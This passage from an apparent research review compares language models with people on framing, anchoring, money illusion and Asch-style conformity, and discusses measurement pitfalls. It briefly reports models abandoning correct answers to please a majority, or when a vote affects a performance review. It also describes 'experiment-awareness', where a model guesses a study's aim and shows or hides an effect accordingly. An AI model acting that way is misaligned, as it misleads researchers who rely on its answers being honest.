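| One fifth | 95% | 13% | 82 points |

(These gaps, too, are calculated before rounding.)

The choices alone don't show how close each decision was, so a gap of 60 or 80 points could come from a response to wording no stronger than the average person's.

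GPT-4o-mini's results without cards, 83 and 23 percent, almost exactly match the row for one third. Human preferences with less variation could fully account for the model's gap, but the human shares come from other scenarios and the match may be partly luck.

Lower variation explains the other models' choices less well. GPT-4o and Gemini usually chose the safe option even under loss wording, where most people gamble, and lower variation can't turn a minority choice into a majority one. A reduction in variation large enough to raise the safe option's share under gain wording from 63 percent to 99 would lower its share under loss wording from 41 percent to about 6, but GPT-4.1 chose the safe option in 38 percent of loss trials. These three models seem to have a stronger general preference for safety than people do, in addition to any response to the wording. Llama chose the gamble more often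 than lower variation alone would predict.

A low temperature can make choices even more uniform. In Pilli and Nallur's chatbot study, which included a decision similar to the disease problem, GPT-4.1 answered for each participant at temperature 0.

| Conversation before the choice | Cohen's h in people | Cohen's h in GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Simple | 0.21 | 1.77 |
| Mentally demanding | 0.73 | 2.45 |

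If the two shares in each comparison were equally far from 50 percent, those in the first row would be 55 and 45 percent for people and 89 and 11 percent for GPT-4.1. In the second row, they would be 68 and 32 percent for people and 97 and 3 percent for GPT-4.1. These gaps partly reflect the temperature setting. Chandramouli and Gernand measured theirs at temperature 1, so those gaps don't.

### Conversational and reasoning models

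Chandramouli and Gernand tested no reasoning models, and they switched off Gemini's reasoning step. Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, compared reasoning and non-reasoning models in an experiment with 20 models and 360 people in the United States. The models and people chose between pairs of gambles presented once as gains and once as losses. One pair offered either an 80 percent chance of winning 5,000 or a certain gain of 3,500. Its loss version offered either an 80 percent chance of losing 5,000 or a certain loss of 3,500.

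The conversational models, such as GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-Chat, were sensitive to the switch between gains and losses and to the order of the options. The reasoning models, including GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-R1, were largely insensitive to both. People were closer to the reasoning models in both respects.

This result doesn't carry over directly to the disease problem, because winning 3,500 and losing 3,500 are different outcomes, not two descriptions of the same one. Ge and colleagues measured consistency as

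1 − average of | p(gain) − (1 − p(loss)) |

where p is the share choosing a particular option from the pair. Someone who maximises average winnings takes the gamble in the gain version, since it pays 4,000 on average, and the certain loss in the loss version. That pattern scores 1. The typical human pattern, a sure gain but a gamble on losses, also scores 1, because the preference reverses completely. Always choosing the certain option scores 0.

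In the disease problem, the scoring would have to be reversed, because always choosing the safe program is consistent there, while switching programs when the wording changes, as people do, is the framing effect. People's high score therefore doesn't mean that they are less prone to the classic effect than conversational models. Chandramouli and Gernand describe reasoning models as largely insensitive to gain-loss framing based on this study, but the study's measure can't show this for two wordings of the same outcome.

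The reasoning models' actual choices correlated at 0.86 to 1 with the choices that maximise average payoff, compared with 0.14 for people. A model that calculates like this in the disease problem will find an average of 200 survivors for every program. It may then recognise that the two versions are equivalent, but it still has to choose between two programs with the same average, and the wording could influence that choice. Testing reasoning models on both versions, with unfamiliar topics as well as the outbreak, would show whether it does.

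Training for mathematical reasoning seems to be the main source of the difference. Ge and colleagues compared open models from the same families, such as Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and its mathematical version, and found that this training brought choices closer to maximising the payoff. In the Olmo 3 models, later training on preferred replies and on checkable answers had no systematic effect, so the difference may arise earlier, when a model learns from worked examples. The difference also depends on how easy the calculation is. When they had to infer the odds from a list of past outcomes, most of the open reasoning models moved much further from maximising their payoff.

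These results make it doubtful that newer models will keep exaggerating the framing effect in simple gambles. If the models calculate the payoffs, the human bias may shrink or disappear in their answers, and researchers who use them as stand-ins would underestimate how much wording affects people. The models' near-unanimous answers are more likely to persist. All the leading models that Ge and colleagues tested were more decisive than the human group, and the reasoning models were generally the most decisive. When the calculated payoffs are equal, even a slight remaining preference could produce a large gap between the two wordings.

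Newer models don't necessarily simulate people better. In Pilli and Nallur's study, which also covered other biases, GPT-4.1 with a minimal instruction reproduced the presence or absence of a human bias in nine of 12 comparisons, while GPT-5 did so in four.

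## Anchoring and other effects that can come out smaller than in people

Most models in the framing experiments overreacted to wording. Results for anchoring, another effect that Tversky and Kahneman made famous, are much less consistent. In some studies models overreact to the anchor, and in others it has no influence on them.

### The anchoring index

Anchoring is the pull of a number that people have just seen on an estimate they then make. In Tversky and Kahneman's 1974 experiment, a wheel of fortune stopped at 10 or 65. Participants said whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was above or below that number, and then estimated the percentage. The median estimate was 25 after the low anchor and 45 after the high one. The anchoring index divides the shift in the median estimate by the distance between the anchors:

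index = (median after high anchor − median after low anchor) / (high anchor − low anchor)

The anchoring index here is (45 − 25)/(65 − 10) = 0.36. An index of 0 means the anchor has no influence, and 1 means estimates follow it fully.

A narrow spread can't inflate this index as it does Cohen's d, but using the median can still exaggerate a slight tendency. If a model repeats the anchor in 60 percent of its answers and gives its own estimate in the rest, the median equals the anchor and the index is 1, whereas the index is 0 if the model repeats the anchor in 40 percent.

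### Why studies disagree

*Anchoring Bias in Large Language Models* (Lou and Sun, 2024) reused 62 questions from a study of people playing an online prediction game. One question was about the temperature in Ottawa on the coming Sunday. The prompt gave the previous Sunday's temperature, 68°F, and then another player's prediction of either 60°F or 76°F. Over 30 runs per condition, GPT-4 had an average anchoring index of about 0.45, compared with 0.61 for people.

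That average combines 12 questions where the anchor was someone's prediction with 42 where it was a fact, such as last week's highest or lowest share price. The index, which is the shift in GPT-4's average answers divided by the distance between the anchors, is about 0.9 for predictions and about 0.25 for facts. People also followed predictions more than facts.

The effect in the same data would be very large if measured with Cohen's d. Given only the first fact, GPT-4 and GPT-4o gave almost exactly the same answer every time in 78 of 108 cases. On one question with anchors 1.88 apart, GPT-4's average moved by 0.20, an anchoring index of about 0.11. The p value was zero, which implies that the answers within each condition didn't vary, so d, which divides by that variation, would be undefined.

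Huang, Bie and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data*, found more anchoring. They asked 11 models 60 questions, each of which had the model judge whether a quantity was above or below an anchor and then estimate the quantity. The paper gives a range of 0.4 to 0.6 for people on its anchoring index. Six models scored at least 0.4, two of them slightly above 0.6. The models below the human range included GPT-4o (0.34) and the reasoning models Qwen3 (0.32) and DeepSeek-R1 (0.28).

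These figures may be somewhat too high, because Huang and colleagues took the absolute value of each question's index before averaging. Shifts away from the anchor and random error therefore counted as anchoring. If the anchors had no effect on a model's answers, but the answers had a standard deviation as large as the distance between the anchors, its average index would still be about 0.14 with 100 answers per condition. This inflates the results most for models whose answers vary most.

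Completely irrelevant numbers had less influence. When a sentence such as "The slot machine stopped on 114" came before a question about a pelican's weight, GPT-4o's answers changed substantially on 13 percent of the questions and Qwen3's on 5 percent. The smallest models were affected on more than 60 percent.

Reasoning models have lower anchoring figures, but they are also larger and were trained differently, so reasoning itself may not be the cause. *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (2026) varied how much models deliberated and found no change in anchoring. Telling the models to restate every number in the prompt reduced anchoring slightly on all five test questions, but the reduction was just short of statistical significance. Anchoring was the only bias in the study that went in the same direction as in people. The others went the opposite way in all seven models, with one exception.

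Newer models don't consistently resist suggested numbers either. In *Prompt Framing Distorts Count Based Evaluation of LLM Error Detection* (2026), models looked for errors in a passage after the prompt suggested how many there were. GPT-5.4 and two Claude models followed the suggestion closely, while two Gemini models barely responded to it. The Gemini models also missed many errors, so their weak response to the suggestion isn't clear evidence of good judgement. The experiment had no human comparison.

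Even a single team could find strong anchoring or none, depending on which defensible set-up it chose. Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, combined nine models, three system prompts, three anchor distances, three ways of presenting the anchor, five questions and two rules for outliers. The 2,430 combinations gave anchoring indices from below zero to above 1, while the usual human range in the paper is 0.3 to 0.6. This comparison exaggerates the difference from people, because each model index comes from one question and human indices also differ between questions.

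### How anchors shift a model's probabilities

Valencia-Clavijo (2025), in *Anchors in the Machine*, avoided random sampling by reading the probabilities directly from six small open models, including GPT-2, Gemma-2B and Llama-2-7B. The questions were variations on the United Nations one, such as the percentage of Asian countries. For each prompt, Valencia-Clavijo calculated the probability of every answer from 0 to 100 percent, rescaled these probabilities so that they added up to 1, and took the average:

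expected estimate = Σ i × p(i)

where p(i) is the rescaled probability of answering i percent.

The high anchor usually raised the expected estimate. With anchors of 10 and 65, the median shift across the models was 7.17 percentage points, compared with 20 in the 1974 experiment, which gives an index of about 0.13 against 0.36. The comparison is rough because the human figure comes from a single question, which Valencia-Clavijo left out of the models' average in case the models had learned it from their training data. None of the six models had instruction tuning, so chat training can't be necessary for anchoring.

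Valencia-Clavijo also estimated how much the anchor contributes to the probabilities. The prompt has four parts: an opening scene, the higher-or-lower question, the request for an estimate, and the anchor. There are eight ways to include or omit the other three parts. The anchor's contribution to an answer, called its Banzhaf value, is the average change from adding the anchor in each of these eight cases:

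β = ⅛ Σ [ v(S with anchor) − v(S) ]

where v(S) is the logarithm of the answer's probability when the prompt contains only the parts in S.

This contribution didn't always change in the same direction as the estimates. In GPT-Neo, a higher anchor often raised the estimate but lowered the anchor's average contribution. This can happen because Valencia-Clavijo averaged the contribution over all 101 possible answers. The average measures whether the anchor makes those answers more likely in general, not whether it favours high percentages over low ones.

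### What the model already knows

Much of the disagreement makes sense if an estimate is a compromise between what someone already believes and the anchor:

estimate = (1 − w) × own estimate + w × anchor

The anchoring index is then simply w. If someone treats both numbers as uncertain evidence with independent errors, the best weight for the anchor is

w = σ²(own) / [ σ²(own) + σ²(anchor) ]

where σ(own) is the typical error of the person's own estimate and σ(anchor) is the error they expect in the anchor. With an expected error of 10 in the anchor, w is 0.01 for someone whose own error is 1, 0.5 if it is 10, and 0.96 if it is 50. A model that knows a fact should therefore ignore the anchor, while a model with no other information may reasonably stay close to it. People often know a little, which puts them in between.

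In *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026), an open model from OpenAI had a median index of 0 on general knowledge and 0.90 to 1.01 on invented quantities, compared with about 0.49 in people. If such a model has an index of 0 on facts it knows and 0.95 on everything else, its average depends entirely on the mix of questions:

| Share of questions the model can answer | Model's average index | Compared with 0.49 in people |
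|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.76 | Exaggerated |
| 50% | 0.48 | About the same |
| 90% | 0.10 | Almost absent |

Huang and colleagues deliberately chose questions whose answers models were unlikely to know, which favours anchoring. Suri and colleagues also asked about a quantity nobody could know, the size of a bartender's book collection. With the midpoints of the two number ranges as anchors, the anchoring index in that experiment was about 0.63 for GPT-3.5 and 0.43 for people (based on averages instead of medians).

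Models resist anchoring when they are certain of an answer, even a wrong one. In *Anchoring Depends on Confidence and Post-Training in Language Models*, Owusu and Feldman (2026) found that confidently wrong models resisted anchors as well as accurate ones did. To predict anchoring, a researcher therefore needs to know how much a model's answers vary without an anchor, as well as how accurate they are.

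A high index can be reasonable when the anchor contains useful information. For example, another player's forecast of Sunday's temperature should get some weight, unlike a roulette number. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (2026) therefore calculates one index for informative anchors and another for irrelevant ones, then subtracts the second from the first. The difference should be large for someone who uses evidence well and close to zero for someone who follows any number.

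### Preferences become more human-like and beliefs more rational

The distinction between having an answer and lacking one may also apply to other biases. In *Behavioral Economics of AI*, Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) gave 16 classic questions to 12 models released between 2022 and 2024 and collected 100 answers per question from each model. Six questions were about preferences, such as whether to take $500 for certain or a 50 percent chance of $1,000. The other ten were about beliefs, including how to judge probabilities from small samples.

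An answer counted as rational if it agreed with standard economic theory, and as human-like if it departed from it the way most people do. The table shows how many questions had a clear majority of each kind.

| Model | Mostly human-like, out of 6 preference questions | Mostly rational, out of 10 belief questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 3 | 8 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 4 | 8 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 5 | 10 |
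| Llama 3 70B | 3 | 5 |

These four models gave human-like answers to preference questions 27 percentage points more often than older models from the same developers, and rational answers to belief questions 41 points more often. On one belief question, the United Nations anchoring problem, GPT-4 and Gemini answered rationally every time, Claude gave the human-like answer in 57 percent of runs, and Llama gave it in every run.

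"Human-like" here only means that a model gave the most common human answer. In 11 of the 15 cases where a model's answers to a preference question were mostly human-like, the model gave the same answer all 100 times. People disagree on these questions, so the models exaggerated the bias even as they became more human-like by this measure. The temperature of 0.5 probably contributed to the uniform answers.

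Harder belief tasks brought some human errors back. Bini and colleagues showed models a chart of a random series in which each value depends partly on the previous one:

x(t) = μ + ρ × x(t − 1) + random error

People tend to overestimate ρ, which measures how strongly each value in a series carries over to the next. The large models' forecasts for the next value implied a ρ close to the true one, but their forecasts five steps ahead implied a ρ that was too high.

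Bini and colleagues suspect that training on human feedback makes preferences more human-like, and that more data and computing power help models find the right statistical answer, but they didn't test either idea. The trend in preferences may have changed since then, because the newer reasoning models in Ge and colleagues' gambling experiment mostly maximised their average payoff.

Explaining the human biases to the models made their answers worse. Bini and colleagues gave them a summary of prospect theory and told them to avoid the mistakes it describes. On three questions related to the theory, the models answered rationally about 29 percentage points less often than when they were told only to act as rational investors.

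### Money illusion in newer models

Money illusion is the tendency to judge amounts by their face value without allowing for inflation. *Money Illusion in Large Language Models* (Ciganovic, Macchitella and Panaccione, 2025) repeats a 1997 study of this effect with six models, including GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Each model answered each question ten times.

In one scenario, Ann gets a 2 percent raise when there is no inflation, and Barbara gets 5 percent when inflation is 4 percent. Barbara's raise is bigger at face value, but Ann gains more purchasing power. The table gives the share of answers that followed face value.

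| Question | People (1997) | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Who is better off economically? | 29% | 2% |
| Who is happier? | 64% | 53% |
| Who is more likely to leave her job? | 65% | 18% |
| Who got the best deal on a house? | 48% | 2% |
| Which bookseller made the better deal? | 87% | 77% |
| Which firm has more morale problems? | 49% | 60% |

The illusion almost disappeared when the models had to compare raises or house sales in economic terms. It remained strong in the questions about happiness and morale, where the right answer depends on how people feel, and in the bookseller question, even though that one is about money.

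The models' answers still depended heavily on wording. In another scenario, a seller could fix a price in advance or let it follow inflation. When the text emphasised real profits, 19 percent of people chose the fixed price and the models never did. When the text emphasised dollar amounts, 41 percent of people chose it, and the models did so in 40 percent of their answers. The change in wording therefore shifted the share by 22 percentage points for people and 40 for the models.

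Standard effect sizes can also make a weaker money illusion look stronger. Cramér's V measures how strongly answers depend on the condition, from 0 to 1. FORRT's *Money Illusion*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, gives a V of 0.26 for the original question about Ann and Barbara and 0.28 for a 2021 replication with people. The models' answers give about 0.67, because most of those answers correctly named Ann as better off and Barbara as more likely to leave, and so changed more between questions than people's did.

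All these percentages are uncertain because they come from only six models, so a single model that always gives the face-value answer adds 17 points. Ciganovic and colleagues also found that the models sometimes mentioned the original study in their answers, so recognizing it may have helped them avoid the illusion.

Exaggeration is therefore common but not universal. Models exaggerate least when they know the answer or can work it out, and the manipulation doesn't change that answer. This is often the case for familiar facts, simple probability problems and comparisons adjusted for inflation. It isn't the case for unknown quantities, feelings and matters of taste, so models are more likely to overreact there.

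## Going along with a majority that is wrong

In the anchoring experiments, models followed a suggested number mainly when they couldn't answer the question on their own. Conformity experiments instead show the model a group whose members all give the same wrong answer. Models usually conform less than people do on questions they can solve, but they can conform more when a question is hard for them or has several acceptable answers.

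### Asch's line experiment

In the 1950s, the psychologist Solomon Asch seated one student with six to eight others who were secretly working for him. Everyone had to say aloud which of three lines was as long as a fourth. People who did this alone almost never made a mistake. On certain trials, the others all named the same wrong line before the student answered.

*The power of social influence* (Franzen and Mader, 2023) reports that students in the original experiment gave a wrong answer on 36.8 percent of critical trials. Franzen and Mader repeated the experiment with 210 people in Bern, who erred on 33 percent of critical trials, or 25 percent when each correct answer earned a Swiss franc. The paper also cites a meta-analysis of 44 close replications, in which the average was 25 percent. A fair human benchmark is therefore 25 to 37 percent, although the rate on single trials in Bern ranged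 from 10 to 47 percent.

These averages combine people who behaved very differently. *Manufacturing Pessimism* points out that about three-quarters of Asch's participants conformed at least once, but about 68 percent of the answers on critical trials were independent.

Psychologists distinguish two reasons for conforming. People may treat the others' answers as evidence about the right one (informational influence), or they may go along to be accepted or to avoid conflict, whatever they privately believe (normative influence).

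### From a room to a prompt

In the text version, the researcher writes the other participants' answers into the prompt (for example, "Participant 1: C"), much as Asch told his helpers what to say. But the model isn't sitting next to anyone, and the task may no longer be easy. In *LLMs Trust Their Own*, Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026) drew Asch's lines as rows of equals signs. When the prompt included no answers from other participants, models with up to 4 billion parameters matched 48 percent of the lines correctly, and those with at least 27 billion matched 96 percent.

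Soffer and colleagues therefore counted only questions that a model had first answered correctly alone, but this doesn't remove lucky guesses. On questions with three options, a small model that could reliably answer 22 percent and guessed on the rest would get 48 percent right, and more than half of its correct answers would be luck. Giving up a guess when seven others disagree is very different from denying what one can plainly see.

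Following the others can even be the best choice. If n peers all give the same answer independently, then

odds that they are right = odds beforehand × (q/e)ⁿ

where q is the chance that a peer picks an answer when it is correct, and e is the chance of picking it when another answer is correct. Suppose peers choose correctly 40 percent of the time among four options and spread their errors evenly, so that q is 0.4 and e is 0.2. Seven matching answers then multiply the odds by 128. Someone who was 95 percent sure of a different answer, with the remaining doubt spread evenly, should switch. If the peers merely copied one another, their answers count as one, the odds only double, and switching would be a mistake. The prompts usually don't reveal which is the case.

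### Seven wrong answers

Soffer and colleagues tested 12 open models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, with 3 to 72 billion parameters. The nine tasks included line comparisons, science questions and logic puzzles. After seeing seven identical wrong answers, each model replied with a single letter at temperature 0. On average, the models adopted the majority's answer in 13.3 percent of cases, compared with the 32 percent that Soffer and colleagues take from Asch.

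One small model, Llama 3.2 3B, reached 40.8 percent, and no other model exceeded 16.9 percent. Without Llama 3.2 3B, the average would be about 10.8 percent. Some switches may also be random. About 4.4 percent of all answers in the study matched neither the correct option nor the majority's. If models switched at random among three wrong options, they would choose the majority's option half as often as the other two combined, so random switching could explain roughly 2 of the 13 points.

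The rate was much higher on some tasks, exceeding 32 percent in 14 of the 108 combinations of model and task. Five of these were on the line task, all with models of 8 billion parameters or fewer. Most of the others involved Llama 3.2 3B or MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult questions with up to ten options. On MMLU-Pro, even the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 exceeded Asch's rate. When answering alone, the models typically solved 48.5 percent of the questions in these 14 combinations, compared with 69 percent in the rest.

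Larger models solved more questions, but size alone didn't significantly predict conformity when the models answered immediately. It did when they explained their reasoning first. Explaining first also halved the average conformity rate, to 6.7 percent. These were ordinary chat models told to reason, not reasoning models. Two models still conformed more than Asch's students on the line task, but none did on any other task.

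Models also responded differently from people to an ally. When one of Asch's helpers gave the correct answer, people's conformity fell from about 32 to 5.5 percent. With one ally, the models' conformity stayed about the same, at 14.1 percent. The four largest models conformed slightly less, while Qwen2.5 7B conformed 9.6 points more. In the smaller models, conformity fell sharply only as the correct answers approached or reached a majority of the seven answers, as it would if the models followed the most common answer.

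Soffer and colleagues then told the models which group they and their peers belonged to. The human figures come from a 1990 experiment by Dominic Abrams and colleagues.

| Who gives the seven wrong answers | People | Models, answering at once | Models, reasoning first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlabelled participants | 32% | 13.3% | 6.7% |
| Own group | 58% | – | – |
| Other group | 8% | – | – |
| Own colour group, Blue | – | 16.4% | 8.0% |
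| Other colour group, Green | – | 4.2% | 4.8% |
| AI assistants | – | 17.4% | 8.1% |
| Humans | – | 11.8% | 7.4% |
| Own model family | – | 16.4% | 8.1% |
| GPT models | – | 6.9% | 4.7% |

The labels shifted the models' answers in the same direction as people's, but by fewer percentage points, partly because the models conformed less to begin with. Compared with the unlabelled condition, a majority from the opposing colour group cut the models' conformity rate by about two-thirds, close to the three-quarters cut in people. A majority from the model's own group raised the rate by about a quarter, compared with about 80 percent in people.

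When a model's own group was wrong and a peer from the other group was right, conformity rose to 21.4 percent on average across the three kinds of group. It reached 35.8 percent when the prompt described the model and the majority as certified for safety and the correct peer as uncertified. No human experiment matches that condition, so the result can't count as an exaggerated human effect.

### One question asked hundreds of times

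Soffer and colleagues recorded one answer per question, which doesn't show how close a model was to switching. In *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models*, Rajasekaran and Vasileiou (2026) measured this by repeating each question 100 times per condition at temperature 1. In October 2026, they tested GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna, Claude Sonnet 5.5, Claude Opus 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Gemini 4 Argon.

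The task was to fill the blank in a sentence, such as one about what Anna felt when she saw trigonometry problems in an exam. Each model first filled the blank freely 100 times. Rajasekaran and Vasileiou then built multiple-choice questions around pairs of words. Some words were ones the model had often produced, while others were new words with a similar or different meaning. The model answered alone and then after reading that 1, 2, 5 or 10 other participants had all chosen the word it favoured less. The conformity shift is

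Δₙ = share choosing that word with n others − share choosing it alone

The table gives the results for questions that included the model's favourite word.

| The word the others chose | Average shift with ten others | Questions with a significant rise for some group size |
|---|---|---|
| Another word the model often produced | 49 points | 31 of 36 |
| New word, nearly the same meaning | 30 points | 38 of 60 |
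| New word, partly the same meaning | 24 points | 28 of 60 |
| New word, very different meaning | 0 points | 0 of 60 |

When GPT-6 Sol answered alone, it always chose "dread" over "anxiety" as the word for Anna's feeling. When five others had chosen "anxiety", it chose "anxiety" in 96 percent of trials. It never chose "excitement", even when ten others had.

With ten other participants, the shift towards words the models already used ranged from 33 points in Claude Opus 5.5 to 73 in Gemini 3.8 Flash. On average, the shift grew as the number of participants rose to five, then changed little. In Asch's experiments, too, increasing the group beyond about three people added little to the effect.

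Current models hardly conform in the last row of the table, which is closest to Asch's experiment because the majority's answer clearly doesn't fit. The other rows resemble a choice between opinions. Franzen and Mader also asked people yes-or-no questions about Swiss politics, and the share answering "yes" was 38 points higher when everyone else said "yes" than when everyone else said "no". This difference is between two opposing majorities, so if both have equal effects, each moves people by about 19 points from what they would say alone. That is less than the models moved between plausible words.

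This comparison probably overstates the difference. The questions differ, and the researchers always had the group choose the word with more room to rise. Also, as with framing, a model's answers vary so little that a moderate influence can reverse nearly all of them.

Rajasekaran and Vasileiou call a model's shift towards words it had already used in its free answers informational, and its shift towards new words closer to normative. The shift towards new words is weak evidence of anything like social pressure, because a word can be missing from 100 free answers and still be one the model would choose from a list. GPT-6 Sol, for example, never wrote "disconnection" in one blank, but chose it in 10 percent of trials when it appeared as an option.

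### Repeated rounds and larger groups

*Do as We Do, Not as You Think* (Weng, Chen and Wang, ICLR 2025) introduced BenchForm, a benchmark of 3,299 difficult reasoning and language questions. Six scripted peers answer before the model. In one version they are wrong straight away, and in another they are right for several rounds before being wrong in the last. The table gives the share of originally correct answers that became wrong.

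| Model | Peers wrong straight away | Peers right in earlier rounds, then wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 7B | 95.3% | 79.4% |
| Llama 3 8B | 61.1% | 54.6% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 39.7% | 28.4% |
| Qwen2 72B | 28.9% | 30.5% |
| GPT-4o | 24.4% | 37.9% |
| Llama 3 70B | 14.7% | 44.4% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 10.0% | 15.3% |

These rates include switches to a wrong answer that the peers hadn't given, so they are somewhat higher than those of Soffer and colleagues. Even so, small models on hard questions clearly exceeded the human range of 25 to 37 percent. Larger models mostly fell within or below that range when the peers were wrong from the start. A good record made the peers more persuasive for some models, notably Llama 3 70B, whose rate rose from 33.9 percent after one earlier round to 44.4 percent after five. This can be reasonable, because people who have been right before deserve more trust.

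Weng and colleagues also reversed the sequence, so that peers were wrong in earlier rounds and right in the last. The five largest models in their series abandoned an average of 47.2 percent of their correct answers. Weng and colleagues count this as conformity, but the models were rejecting a correct majority, which is the opposite of what Asch's students did.

In this reversed version, Llama 3 70B's rate fell from 69.9 to 32.6 percent when only three of the six peers agreed. But in Qwen2 72B, after peers had earned trust, a single dissenter raised the rate from about 30 to 40 percent.

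The remedies were equally uneven. A system prompt encouraging independent thought lowered conformity in both models that Weng and colleagues tested. Asking the model to double-check its answer lowered Llama 3 70B's conformity rate with trusted peers from 44.4 to 22.8 percent, but raised Qwen2 72B's from 30.5 to 45.0 percent, because it often switched from its own answer to the majority's.

### Evidence, approval or a repeated pattern

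A high conformity rate may mean that a model uses the other answers as evidence, that it agrees to please, or that it continues a pattern in the prompt. Different comparisons can help distinguish these explanations.

A model that weighs evidence should keep the answers it was confident about. In *Conformity in Large Language Models*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) measured a model's confidence as the probability it gave its chosen option before it saw the majority's answer. Models were significantly more confident on questions where they never conformed than on those where they conformed at least once. But an uncertain answer is easier to overturn for any reason, so testing whether models weigh evidence also requires peers who differ in how much they know.

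Bito, Nishimoto and colleagues (2026) made such a comparison in *Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity*. They asked six models to vote on whether to display a banana or an apple in a room, after assigning each model a preference and telling it that others disagreed. Five of the six followed the others more often when those people had seen the room and noted its lighting. But evidence can't fully explain conformity. In the experiment by Soffer and colleagues, labelling peers as members of Group Green sharply reduced conformity, even though the label has no bearing on whether they are right.

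Researchers can test whether agreement is meant to please others by comparing public and private answers. *Quantifying compliance and acceptance through public and private social conformity* notes that human studies have compared separate groups, so differences among the participants can blur the results. A model can answer the same question under both conditions. Bito and colleagues found that four of their six models conformed more in a named ballot than in a secret one. GPT-5.1 barely reacted to the named ballot but conformed much more when the vote would also count in its performance review.

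The size of these effects means little, because most of the models ran at or near temperature 0, where a slight shift in preference can completely change the answer. The models may also have been writing how an employee would act in such a meeting.

Sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user, is a less likely cause. Chat training can encourage it, but Soffer and colleagues point out that the peers aren't the user, and Zhu and colleagues found that base models conformed more than their instruction-tuned versions.

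The third possibility is that after "C" has appeared seven times, another "C" is a likely continuation. Zhu and colleagues replaced the list of answers with one sentence saying that all the earlier participants had chosen that option. Conformity fell substantially even though the information was the same, so repetition accounts for part of the effect. It can't be the whole cause, because the same seven letters had much less influence under a Group Green label, and ten repetitions of "excitement" had none. A stricter test would put the same letters in the prompt without attributing them to anyone.

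## Whether models act out the textbook account

Asch's line experiment is one of the most frequently retold studies in psychology. A model that reads seven identical wrong answers may repeat them because it has learned how participants in such experiments behave. The same suspicion arose about GPT-4o's essays on Putin, because the choice effect was closer to the textbook account than to the latest replication.

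According to the textbook hypothesis, training text describes famous experiments by their headline result and seldom mentions the many participants who didn't show it, so a model playing a participant reproduces that result. If every simulated participant behaves like the typical one in the story, the raw difference between conditions grows and the spread shrinks. The textbook account is therefore compatible with the explanation that answers vary too little, and may partly explain why they do.

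### How textbooks retell Asch

In *Textbook coverage of this classic social psychology study has become increasingly biased*, Jarrett (2015) describes a survey of 20 introductory textbooks by the psychologist Richard Griggs. Only one book gave the share of answers on Asch's critical trials that went against the majority, 63.2 percent, while 14 gave the 36.8 percent that followed it. Sixteen books mentioned the 75 percent of participants who gave in at least once, but none mentioned the 95 percent who resisted at least once. In *The truth about our norm core*, Harford (2015) notes that only six of 123 participants went along with the group on all 12 trials.

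The Psychologist, a magazine of the British Psychological Society, reports that textbooks give similarly one-sided accounts of Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments and the Stanford prison experiment. Textbooks now give Milgram more pages than before, so lack of space can't be the reason. PsyPost's *Psychology textbooks still misrepresent famous experiments and controversial debates* covers a later review of textbooks from 2018, which found more errors on classic experiments than on some biological topics.

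This supports the first part of the hypothesis for textbooks. But models also learn from the original articles, replications and critics like these, and the surveys didn't cover training data.

It is less obvious that models act out the textbook account. Most of the textbooks give the 36.8 percent figure, and a model that had learned it and acted on it would conform in about 37 percent of runs, as people do. The effect becomes exaggerated only if the model treats "people conform" as a description of what each participant does.

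Research on simulated people calls this kind of distortion a caricature, which *CoMPosT* (2023) defines as a simulation that exaggerates the characteristics that set a persona apart, and so makes the persona easier to identify. Giving in to the group sets a participant in Asch's experiment apart from anyone else comparing lines, so a caricature of that participant would give in nearly every time.

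### Recall, scripts and guesses about the aim

A model could give the textbook answer by recalling a specific result, such as what people chose in the disease problem. If so, the effect should mostly disappear when researchers replace the published text with new content.

A model could also follow a general script, such as "people avoid risks when the options are gains and take them when the options are losses". A script works with new content too, as long as the model treats the task as that kind of study.

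The model could also guess what the experimenter hopes to find. Psychologists call the cues that reveal the experimenter's aim "demand characteristics". *The PIMMUR Principles* (2025), an audit of social simulations, cites a 1959 study by Martin Orne in which the expected effect appeared only among participants who could state the hypothesis. *LLM-based Human Simulations Have Not Yet Been Reliable* (2025) calls the counterpart in models "experiment-awareness". A model can guess the aim without knowing about earlier studies. It might then show the effect to help the experimenter, or resist it to look unbiased.

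| | New content replaces the published text | The prompt names the experiment | People showed no effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recalling a specific result | Effect mostly disappears | Little change if the text is already recognisable | No effect |
| Following a general script | Effect remains | Effect grows | An effect can appear |
| Guessing the experimenter's aim | Effect remains if the aim is still clear | Effect grows or shrinks | An effect can appear |

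Scripts and guesses make similar predictions, so they are hard to tell apart. Recall is easier to test.

### What happened when the prompt named the experiment

In *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, the independent researcher Joy Bose tested models on a benchmark called PsyAgentBench. The prompt named the experiment in half of the runs and presented the same questions as a routine task in the other half. The content was either the textbook version or an invented one with the same structure. For example, strings of symbols replaced Asch's lines, and fictional logistics failures replaced the disease outbreak.

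Bose also used three personas: a blank one, a warm, cooperative person who values group harmony, and a sceptic who is comfortable disagreeing with others. The temperature was 0.7. The 41,904 published trials cover seven experiments, two of which failed because of their design. Bose tested three models in the conformity experiment, and only gpt-oss-120B, an open model from OpenAI, completed the other four. The table gives gpt-oss-120B's results without a persona, next to the human figures that Bose used.

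| | People | Textbook content, not named | Textbook content, named | Invented content, not named | Invented content, named |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conformity to a wrong majority | 37% | 0% | 83.3% | 0% | 39.2% |
| Framing gap, in points | 50 | 2.0 | 61.9 | 1.9 | 78.7 |
| Anchoring index | 0.49 | 0 | 0 | 0.95 | 1.01 |
| Sunk cost effect, in points | 35 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Refusals in the group experiment | – | 14.4% | 23.8% | 19.4% | 10.0% |

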